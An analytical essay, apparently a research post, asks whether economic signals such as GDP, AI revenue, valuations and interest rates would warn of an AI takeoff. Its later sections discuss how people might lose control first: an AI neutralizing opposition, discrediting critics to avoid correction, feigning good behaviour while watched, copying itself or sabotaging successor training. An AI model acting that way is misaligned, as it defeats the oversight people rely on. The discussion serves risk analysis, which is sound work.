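World growth in 2026 was still ordinary. In October the IMF forecast 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). All four of its forecasts that year were between 3.0% and 3.3%. Its forecast for 2027 was 3.4%, unchanged from July (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026).

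So far AI has affected GDP mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Jason Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centers. Spending on data centers and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026 this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and imports don't add to US output. Adding the effect of the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more, brings the estimate to about 0.6%.

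Imported chips do count toward world output, because some country made them. Spending of 1.3% of US GDP is roughly $440 billion, or less than half a percent of the world economy. It built up over about two years, so it added perhaps 0.2 points a year to world growth, before any knock-on effects. That is smaller than the 0.3-point change in the IMF's figure for 2025 world growth between one October and the next.

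This part of growth is also a poor measure of what AI can do. Furman estimates that if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, US growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year. GDP growth could therefore fall while AI systems kept improving.

AI's contribution to productivity is the effect that matters for a takeoff, and Furman calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far, and think the recent improvement in US productivity probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two measures over the year to early 2026. Output per hour grew by about 2.5%, but a measure that excludes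 the effects of added capital and more intensive use of workers and equipment grew by only 0.07%. One year of either measure is weak evidence, given how much the productivity figures for 1996 were later revised.

AI's abilities were advancing much faster than these figures. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. They cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. They also found that most companies were using AI lightly or not at all.

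AI can evidently become very good at mathematics and programming while changing GDP by a fraction of a percent. Anyone who had judged AI's progress by world economic growth up to 2026 would have missed almost all of it. GDP is a lagging signal only if the growth comes later, and the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effect can't establish that it will. Companies may need more time to adopt AI. But if the tasks AI does best are not the ones that limit output, faster growth could be decades away.

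World growth of 3.1% in 2026 is compatible with a one-year doubling that starts in 2032, and also with no takeoff. In the tripling model, the world economy grows by an ordinary 3.3% in the year that begins six years before the first one-year doubling.

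## Economic signals that could come before GDP growth

GDP figures show a takeoff late because AI has to become a noticeable part of the economy before it changes the total. Other economic data measure AI more directly or depend on what investors expect, so they could give earlier warning. By late 2026, AI developers' revenue, their market value and spending on data centers had all risen enormously, while world GDP growth was an ordinary 3.1%. These signals move earlier than GDP, but they could also rise this much without a takeoff following.

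### Revenue

An AI developer's sales can multiply many times while they are still tiny next to the world economy, and companies count them every month. Anthropic reports a "run rate", which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives a run rate of $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026. Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion in May, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put it at about $81 billion by October 31. The run rate therefore grew twentyfold in fifteen months, or about elevenfold a year, though growth since May has slowed to a little under fourfold a year.

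Such figures can be unreliable, as reports about OpenAI show. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, cites a report that the run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November and about the same two months earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives revenue for the whole quarter as $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate.

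Part of the gap comes from different definitions. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) says OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Anthropic annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, using internal data that no outsider has verified.

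Growth rates are even harder to estimate. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, which would be fivefold growth if it continued for a year, but then its run rate stopped growing for two months. Forlini reports that this was at least partly because OpenAI's latest model was poorly received, and that competition was increasing. A developer can lose customers to a rival, or cut prices to keep them, while total use of AI keeps growing. The industry's total revenue is therefore a better signal than any one company's.

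Revenue can also fail to reflect a takeoff. Internal use brings in no sales, so a developer could use its best system to speed up its own research without changing its revenue.

### When AI revenue would equal world output

Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualized revenue of about $131 billion. World output in 2026 will be about $128 trillion at market exchange rates, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October forecast. The two companies' revenue is about 0.1% of that and would have to grow nearly 1,000-fold to match it.

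In his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano guessed that AI revenue was then in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year. The table applies growth rates in that range to the late-2026 figure.

| Annual growth in revenue | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion | Reaches $128 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Late 2029 | Early 2033 | Late 2036 |
| Threefold | Fall 2028 | Fall 2030 | Early 2033 |
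| Fourfold | Spring 2028 | Around the start of 2030 | Late 2031 |

The starting figure leaves out other developers, including Google, but this affects the dates less than the growth rate does. If the true total were twice as large, threefold growth would reach each level about seven and a half months sooner. In April, the IMF put 2026 world output at about $223 trillion measured by purchasing power. Using that measure would delay the last date by about six months. Twofold instead of threefold growth would delay it by more than three and a half years.

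None of these dates is a forecast. Few things grow a thousandfold without slowing down, and Anthropic's own growth has slowed since spring.

Revenue also overstates a company's contribution to GDP, which is its value added, or its sales minus what it buys from other companies to produce them. If a software company pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays a cloud provider $60 for computing, Anthropic adds only $40. Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense, so its revenue is probably much larger than its value added. The software company's $100 payment contributes to GDP only as part of the price of what that company sells to final buyers. Adding up the revenue of AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers would count much of the same money two or three times.

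AI revenue can overstate AI's effect on output. If a company replaces $100,000 of human work with $20,000 of AI, AI revenue rises by $20,000, but output rises only if the displaced worker produces something else or the company expands. Revenue can also understate the effect, because customers often gain far more than they pay. AI revenue could therefore equal today's world output without world output doubling, or world output could double while AI revenue was much smaller than today's output.

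Under Christiano's test, a slow takeoff is very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before transformative AI arrives. Revenue at its late-2026 level leaves the question open. If revenue triples each year and transformative AI arrives in 2028, revenue will have reached at most about $1.3 trillion, well short of his condition. An arrival at the start of 2032 would give revenue time to reach about $37 trillion, which would meet it. So if revenue grows steadily, much of the disagreement about slow takeoff is about when transformative AI will arrive.

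#### The notice that revenue could add

The tripling model gives a rough idea of how much earlier a takeoff could show up in revenue than in GDP growth. If AI revenue equaled AI output, which in practice it wouldn't, revenue would reach 1% of human output about 4.2 years before the first one-year doubling started, and quarterly results would show it within a couple of months. The first unmistakable annual growth figure would appear only about 1.75 years before the doubling. People who acted on revenue instead of waiting for that figure would gain more than two years, wherever the point of no return fell.

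AI revenue gives less warning when AI grows faster. If AI output quadrupled each year, revenue would reach 1% of human output 2.8 years before the one-year doubling. If AI output grew tenfold each year, revenue would reach that level only 13 months before. Plenty of industries also pass 1% of world output without transforming the rest of the economy, as the car and oil industries did long ago. Revenue would therefore be a strong warning only if it were both large and still growing rapidly.

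### Market valuations

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years, so they can rise as soon as investors expect AI to transform the economy. Kokotajlo considers an objection to his case against GDP, which is that AI will probably have major economic uses before the point of no return, so we could track the valuation of AI companies. He agrees that the market value of leading AI projects is "a significantly better proxy" than world output and says he would like to see the idea explored.

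The proxy has become easier to observe since Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its valuation changes mainly when it raises money. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune, and at $965 billion in a funding round in spring 2026. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 4 the shares were 45% above their offering price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion, twelve times the value a year earlier.

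That is a dramatic change, but it is unclear what it implies about a takeoff. An investor who cares only about the average outcome would pay $2.2 trillion either for a company certain to be worth that much or for a 5% chance of one worth $44 trillion. Apple was worth $5.1 trillion in November, and people don't generally treat that as evidence that world output is about to double.

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Anthropic opened at a value of $2.01 trillion and lost about an eighth of it by the close, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On December 4, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8%. Forlini attributes falls in AI stocks that day to the report about OpenAI's revenue and to turmoil after a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive.

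A longer boom can also mislead. The Nasdaq share index rose about fivefold between 1995 and March 2000, then lost more than three quarters of its value by late 2002. Investors were right that the internet would change daily life, but world economic growth stayed on its old trend.

Valuations may also fail to rise before a danger. Shareholders are paid from profits, and competition could pass most of the gains from AI to customers. Governments could also tax the profits or take over the companies. If AI killed everyone, the shares would be worth nothing, so investors who expected that would have no reason to bid them up. A high valuation is evidence that investors expect a company to become very profitable, and possibly that they expect AI to stay under control.

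### Investment in chips and data centers

Developers need computers before they can train a model or serve customers, and data centers take years to plan and build. Investment should therefore come before revenue and growth. Furman estimates that the US spends about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment. That is already more than six times the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, although those data centers also serve many other companies.

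Signed contracts give an even earlier signal. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in an updated filing that it had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes reports that a filing about a week later raised the total for purchases and leases to $900.9 billion. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less.

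Anthropic's payment schedule looks less like a bet on explosive growth than the total does. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and a cumulative $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments between late 2027 and the end of 2030 therefore average about $117 billion a year, less than one and a half times Anthropic's current run rate. If its revenue tripled every year, it would exceed $7 trillion by the end of 2030, and payments on this scale would be a tiny part of it. Either Anthropic isn't planning on such growth or it expects to sign many more contracts. The commitments are a minimum, so we can't tell which from them.

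Construction shows what companies hope to sell, and they can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers would need for years. Borrowing can keep a boom going after its prospects have worsened, and higher borrowing costs can end one even while the technology is improving. The IMF assumed in its October forecast that the boom in AI demand would moderate, the Associated Press reported.

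Investment data can also give no warning of a sudden advance. A developer that finds a much better training method could use it on computers it already owns. It could also move chips from serving customers to research, which requires no new construction and might even reduce revenue.

### Real interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high, whether people thought the AI would enrich them or kill them. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, and expecting to be much richer later also gives them more reason to borrow now. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

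The usual formula for the first effect is

r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person and ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ, because people may not live to collect what they lend.

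In theory, interest rates, unlike share prices, would respond to expectations of a catastrophe as well as to expectations of growth. Chow and his coauthors wrote that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either markets correctly judged transformative AI unlikely in that period, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which studies how to use market prices to forecast the technology.

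However, interest rates respond weakly to a modest probability. Suppose people think there is a chance p that within 30 years AI will either kill them or make them so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. A dollar due in 30 years is then worth to them about 1 − p times what it otherwise would be, so the annual rate on a 30-year loan rises by −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Probability of transformative AI within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
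|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a 0.35-point increase in interest rates. Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of transformative AI, but poor evidence that they rule it out. A small chance of long stagnation could also cancel the effect of a small chance of takeoff on rates, because people save more when they fear being poor.

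Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the theory itself. The formula treats growth as more of what people already consume, but growth can also bring products that don't exist yet. Someone who expects a treatment in 2040 that adds decades of healthy life has a good reason to save for it, even if they expect to be rich. The catastrophe argument has a similar weakness, since a person who fears disaster may still plan for the futures in which they survive, where savings might be very valuable.

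Rising interest rates wouldn't prove that a takeoff was coming. In October 2026 an IMF official listed rising bond yields as a growing problem, alongside the risk of an AI-related fall in share prices. Expectations of a takeoff could have raised yields, but so could expected inflation, which is included in ordinary bond yields. The IMF expected global inflation of 4.7% that year, with oil prices up by nearly 41%, according to the Associated Press. Investors might also have wanted higher returns because governments owed so much.

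### Economic triggers for policy

Waiting for GDP growth to accelerate reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeoff within five years. An early signal, such as a tenfold rise in a developer's valuation, might appear in 90% of cases where a takeoff is coming and 30% of cases where it isn't. Seeing it would raise the probability to 25%. If world growth of 10% also appeared before 90% of takeoffs but in only 1% of other cases, seeing it would raise the probability to 91%. These inputs are invented, but they show why an early signal might justify preparing a response without justifying the most costly measures.

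A few existing policies and proposals use economic thresholds, though mostly for other purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, places its heavier duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These duties include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI passed that revenue level long before AI had any clear effect on world growth. The threshold mainly spares small companies the cost of compliance, so crossing it is weak evidence of how dangerous a developer's systems are.

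In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues propose that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The commitment would apply once a company's annual profit reached a set share of world output, and the portion owed could rise with profits. A 1% threshold would be about $1.28 trillion at today's prices. Anthropic's revenue run rate is about a sixteenth of that, and the company lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Such a trigger could spread the gains from AI, but it would probably come too late to help keep AI under control.

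Developers can also act without any economic trigger. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He cited security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic made the decision in a year when the world economy was growing by about 3%, and for reasons that growth figures don't measure.

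## Ways the chance to intervene could end before growth accelerates

Growth figures are useful as a warning only if people can still slow AI down when the figures are published. People clearly still could in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed its next model. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that people may lose this ability before growth accelerates, whereas Christiano expects growth to accelerate first.

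### Why the dates could be far apart

Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that anything except AI, such as fusion power, space mining or 3D printing, would speed up the economy within about twenty years. If growth and loss of control both depend on AI, but on different abilities with different delays, growth accelerates first only if

date of growth abilities + delay before growth < date of takeover abilities + delay before people lose control.

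Suppose AI that could speed up the economy arrives in 2030 and takes four years to spread, while AI that could escape human control arrives in 2032 and takes one year to do so. People would lose control in 2033, a year before growth accelerates in 2034, even though the economically useful AI arrived two years before the dangerous one.

Kokotajlo didn't claim to be confident about whether people would lose control before or after growth accelerates. He later wrote, however, that most of the risk from AI comes from cases where they lose control first. That stronger claim depends on whether there are plausible ways for this to happen.

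### How people could lose control first

Taking political or military power might require only a few AI systems, whereas speeding up the world economy requires a great many cheap ones. New AI abilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI costing a million dollars a day could become the real power behind a political leader but would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Growth also needs new factories, and new companies have to compete with established ones that have already paid for theirs. A war or coup can be over sooner, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

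An AI with harmful goals might only need to stop people from correcting it, rather than take power, since delay would then help it. If the method used to make the AI safe had failed, the AI could support the respected people who were already saying it had worked. Kokotajlo thought this would be fairly easy because, in 2020, the opposition was "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. The opposition is now much bigger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. An AI would now have to win over or discredit people who run the leading companies, which is probably harder than getting officials to ignore a few bloggers.

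People could also end the chance to intervene by using AI that has no goals of its own. A company or government project that dismissed the risks might use its latest systems to persuade others that it was right. Persuasive AI could also damage public debate enough to prevent agreement on safety rules. A commenter on Kokotajlo's argument gave about an 80% chance that risks from AI persuasion would materialize within ten years, for example by influencing major political outcomes, and about an 80% chance that language models would not push annual growth above 20% in that time. Influencing an election falls far short of ending people's ability to reduce the risk from AI, but the forecast is an example of expecting serious political effects without an economic boom.

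In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research secret and off the market. AI would then keep advancing while the economy grew more slowly than the technology allowed.

Research could also advance faster than deployment even if developers kept nothing secret. Suppose a new generation of AI research tools appears every six months, and each takes two years to spread through the economy. By the time the first generation raises growth, developers have built four more, and any of them might be dangerous.

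Finally, causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but that none could noticeably accelerate world growth, to something like 9% a year. "Dozens" is debatable, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and even a nuclear war might not permanently end humanity's prospects. But destroying things generally takes fewer steps than building them, and an AI or a group of people might use the threat of destruction as blackmail.

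All these cases assume that AI's important abilities arrive separately. If they arrive together, AI could go from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply, and people would lose control shortly before growth accelerated. Kokotajlo concludes that growth is a poor guide in either case. That doesn't quite follow, because abilities could also arrive separately in a reliable order, with the economically useful ones coming well before the others. This is roughly what Christiano expects.

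Having many routes makes it more likely that at least one will occur, but by less than if the routes were independent. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one occurring. Most of the routes in this section need AI to become strategically capable before the economy has made much use of comparable systems, so evidence that companies adopt AI quickly would count against nearly all of them.

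### Two takeoffs that the definitions classify differently

Kokotajlo would define slow takeoff by what the world is like in the period before the first potential point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that

- smaller failures have given people something to learn from;
- the most important AI systems differ from one another;
- many people are worried about the risk;
- several developers are close to the frontier;
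- the world has already become visibly strange.

These conditions are harder to measure than GDP but closer to what people want from a slow takeoff. He gives two examples in which his definition and the four-year criterion give different results.

In one scenario, companies invent robots, self-driving cars and other profitable products several years before anyone builds an AI that can escape control. There are plenty of smaller failures and the public is alarmed, so this takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition. But the products take years to spread around the world, while the dangerous AI quickly neutralizes its opposition. People lose control when growth is still about 3%. By the time the older inventions are in wide use, much more advanced ones have arrived, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%, so the takeoff is fast by the four-year criterion.

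In the other example, a government works with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centers. They build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, so hardly any employer would want it. But the AI is good at predicting human behavior and soon neutralizes its opposition, perhaps by convincing the government that it is safe under certain restrictions. Those restrictions, the high cost and a shortage of computers then slow its effect on the economy. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by the four-year criterion, but it is fast by Kokotajlo's definition because the dangerous AI arrived with little warning.

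Growth figures give no useful warning in either example. People in the "fast" takeoff world still have years of other warnings, while people in the "slow" takeoff world have very few. Kokotajlo expects the two definitions to agree more often than not, but doesn't think the correlation is very strong.

### European conquest as a precedent

The European empires offer a possible precedent for power changing hands before growth accelerates. Kokotajlo notes that by 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Yet world output in Roodman's series still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He argues that most non-Europeans had already passed something like a point of no return before growth picked up. Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution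 but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 1.5 and 15 years.

One commenter objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast by ancient standards. At that rate, a population would have grown more than 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas typical estimates are that the world's population grew around 50-fold.

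Kokotajlo replied that in his figures for world output, 1700 is the first date at which an observer could reasonably have suspected a new and faster kind of growth, and that the point of no return had passed by then. The commenter compared this to US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with a cautious observer convinced only at the end. The two found they disagreed less than they had thought, and Kokotajlo said he now considered the precedent weaker support for the idea that control could be lost long before growth accelerates. The exchange suggests that a change can be well under way in the leading country before it is clear in world totals.

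Disease is another complication. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a chapter of a history textbook, says smallpox greatly weakened the Aztec capital's army and mattered as much to the city's fall as Spanish arms and strategy. In a discussion of Kokotajlo's earlier work on the conquistadors, a critic argued that disease was the main cause. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. The critic attributed this to Africans' immunity to the diseases that had devastated the Americas.

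Kokotajlo answered that the Portuguese had no such help in the Indian Ocean, where Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports with about a thousand European soldiers. He also argued that the Aztecs and Incas would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing 90% of their people. The critic thought that a society with such losses could no longer function or command an army, and that taking ports was a much smaller feat than conquering civilizations. Kokotajlo agreed to add disease and chaos to his list of possible causes. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that reading more history did not change his overall opinion.

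The conquistador precedent shows that a small group can gain lasting power over a much larger one without first creating a worldwide boom. It doesn't show how likely an AI is to do the same, because the conquistadors arrived as armed outsiders backed by a state, while an AI would start on computers that its developers own and can switch off. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison.

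### Christiano's case that growth comes first

Christiano argues that because a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, somebody will probably have a slightly less powerful AI before anyone has an extremely powerful one. He thinks the weaker AI would already affect the economy and military strength nearly as much. He considers this pattern very common in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

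Christiano argues that the profit motive would produce this pattern. If a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could radically transform the world, and make enormous profits for those six months. The same reasoning applies to an AI that could win a war, because a rival could have used a slightly weaker one to win sooner.

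He also expects the delay between invention and use to shrink. Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be quick to deploy, so AI of intermediate power should take an intermediate time. Kokotajlo later described a conversation in which Christiano gave examples of AI products with far shorter development cycles than past technologies. Companies could use such products, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful, but they didn't change his position much.

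A simpler objection to Kokotajlo is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to seize control, so the economy should accelerate somewhat before then. Kokotajlo replies that accelerating world growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that this 30% could well include enough tasks to cause a point of no return.

That reply works only if AI could do the tasks but companies haven't yet handed them over. If companies had automated 30% of tasks and AI merely kept pace with people, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, on top of ordinary growth. That would bring average growth to about 7% a year if spread over ten years, or about 23% if spread over two, and people would notice either rate. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on a substantial delay between AI being able to do tasks and companies using it for them, while Christiano's depends on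 that delay being short.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's answers

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of a technology usually come first, but he denies that similar technologies have similar effects. In his 2021 comments on Christiano's argument, he asked where to find the earlier company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and 10% of its market value, or the cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and handled 10% as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery behind human intelligence, but they haven't had 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

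Some processes also have thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If it is 0.999, a chain reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the reaction is about 22,000 times as strong as it was at the start. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI may behave like this, so a small technical advance could turn research whose improvements die out into research where each improvement leads to more.

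An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well, because people might catch it, but it would lose that reason once it could hide everything. The weaker system therefore might not cause a smaller version of the disaster that a more capable one would cause later, and developers could mistake its caution for safety.

Christiano responds to the argument from chimpanzees that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more steadily. On self-improvement, he replied that if one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month and would have set off the explosion first. He expects AI to double the speed of research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. This would still be extremely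 quick, but AI would already be doing a great deal of visible work when the speedup began.

They also disagreed about investment. Yudkowsky pointed to the sudden advance in computer Go made by DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had dominated. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it became transformative, leaving few cheap and important advances to find. Yudkowsky answered that a large total doesn't mean anybody is investing in the right place. His example was the Wright brothers, who spent very little compared with all research on transport, but nobody else was working on quite the same thing.

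#### Regulation and the growth trend

Yudkowsky's claim about GDP is partly separate from his views on intelligence. He expects growth to stay on trend until the world ends, because regulation and slow institutions limit the economy more than a lack of intelligence does. He argued that designing a vaccine can take a day, while getting permission to sell it takes years. Similarly, a company with the technology to end the world might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but everyone would be dead a few years before regulators could approve it.

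Christiano answered that people could still build factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments will block them, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. His argument seems right in the long run, since a country that allowed automated factories could grow quickly while others stood still. It is less convincing over two or three years, because even a permissive country needs time to build the factories.

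Christiano also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. His case for a gradual takeoff depends on people using the intermediate systems.

#### What has happened since 2021

AI developers have earned and spent far more money since then, much as Christiano expected. In 2021 he described the coding assistants of the time as nearly useless and predicted that they would improve until they sped up programming very significantly. But Yudkowsky had said he would be only mildly surprised by very good coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar AI entertainment industry without a more general intelligence. Ordinary world growth in 2026 fits both their views.

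In 2023 a proponent of slow takeoff suggested counting AI revenue as evidence. Suppose that under fast takeoff, annual revenue just before takeoff is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between $10 million and $10 trillion. The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, $131 billion, is about 69% of the way up that range on a logarithmic scale. The chance of revenue getting this far was therefore 31% under fast takeoff, while under slow takeoff it was nearly certain, so the evidence favors slow takeoff by about three to one. Somebody who had thought the two equally likely would now put slow takeoff at 76%.

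The weak point is the even spread of probabilities. A skeptic replied that fast takeoff implies nothing about revenue from ordinary AI, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly a radioactive element decays. The proponent answered that fast takeoff must at least imply that ordinary AI won't transform the world first. If so, most of the evidence will come only when revenue reaches the trillions.

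People can also draw different conclusions from ordinary growth. Kokotajlo argued that if human-level AI were to arrive in 2030, Christiano's view would imply that the economy should already be accelerating. Christiano and Cotra took the lack of acceleration mostly as evidence that such AI was further away, while Kokotajlo took it mostly as evidence that takeoff would be fast. With growth still at 3.1% in 2026, anyone who expects transformative AI before 2030 has a strong reason to expect little or no warning from GDP.

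### How much useful notice would remain

The model in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, in which AI output triples every year, can put rough numbers on the disagreement. In that model, the first unmistakable growth figure appears about 1.75 years before AI output equals human output. Suppose people lose control when AI output reaches some fraction f of human output. With human output held steady, that happens ln(1/f)/ln 3 years before the two are equal, so

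useful notice = 1.75 − ln(1/f)/ln 3 years.

If f is 10%, people lose control about 2.10 years before AI output equals human output, and useful notice is −0.35 years. Allowing human output to grow by 3% a year changes the results by less than a month.

The table also includes people who act a year earlier, on the ambiguous 5.6% growth figure. Others see the first unmistakable annual figure only ten months before AI output equals human output, because of when the calendar year ends.

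| AI output when people lose control, as a share of human output | Useful notice from the 5.6% figure | Useful notice from the first unmistakable figure | Useful notice if the calendar falls badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.4 years | −2.4 years | −3.4 years |
| 10% | 0.65 years | −0.35 years | −1.3 years |
| 30% | 1.65 years | 0.65 years | −0.3 years |
| 100% | 2.75 years | 1.75 years | 0.8 years |

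Suppose AI output equals human output at the start of 2040, and people lose control once AI produces 10% as much as they do. They would then lose control in late November 2037. The figure that would have convinced economists comes out about four months later, at the end of March 2038. People get useful notice from that figure only if they keep control until AI produces at least about 15% as much as they do.

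These thresholds are invented, and no one knows the real one. If thresholds of 10%, 30% and 100% were equally likely, useful notice would average about eight months, but in one of the three cases it would come too late. Even eight months would be too short for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

The table also assumes that danger depends on how much AI is producing in the economy. If it depends on what the best systems *could* do, each year of delay in adoption cuts useful notice by a year. Suppose companies take a year to put new abilities to work, and people lose control when AI could produce 30% as much as humans do. Because AI output triples each year, its actual output is only 10% of human output at that point, so useful notice falls from 0.65 years to −0.35. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% would have the same effect.

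### AI that developers use before they sell it

Part of the delay occurs inside the companies that build AI. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, defines internal deployment in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) as making an AI system available only within the company that developed it. It considers automated AI research one of the most consequential uses of such systems.

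Companies using AI for their own AI research could speed up AI a great deal while barely affecting GDP. Statisticians generally value software and research that a company produces for itself by what they cost. If an AI did the work of a thousand researchers for the cost of ten, the national accounts would record roughly the cost of ten.

Safety rules have often focused on the moment of release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that testing before release makes sense for products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. An AI system can also cause harm while only its developer has it. Thieves could steal it, for example, or it could act against the company. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, warns of AI that makes unauthorized copies of itself on company servers, leaks its own code or sabotages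 the training of its successors. IAPS also says internal systems may be significantly ahead of public ones, particularly in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. AI laws passed or proposed in 2025 differ in whether they cover the period before release. Some apply only to systems that outsiders can use, and others exempt research.

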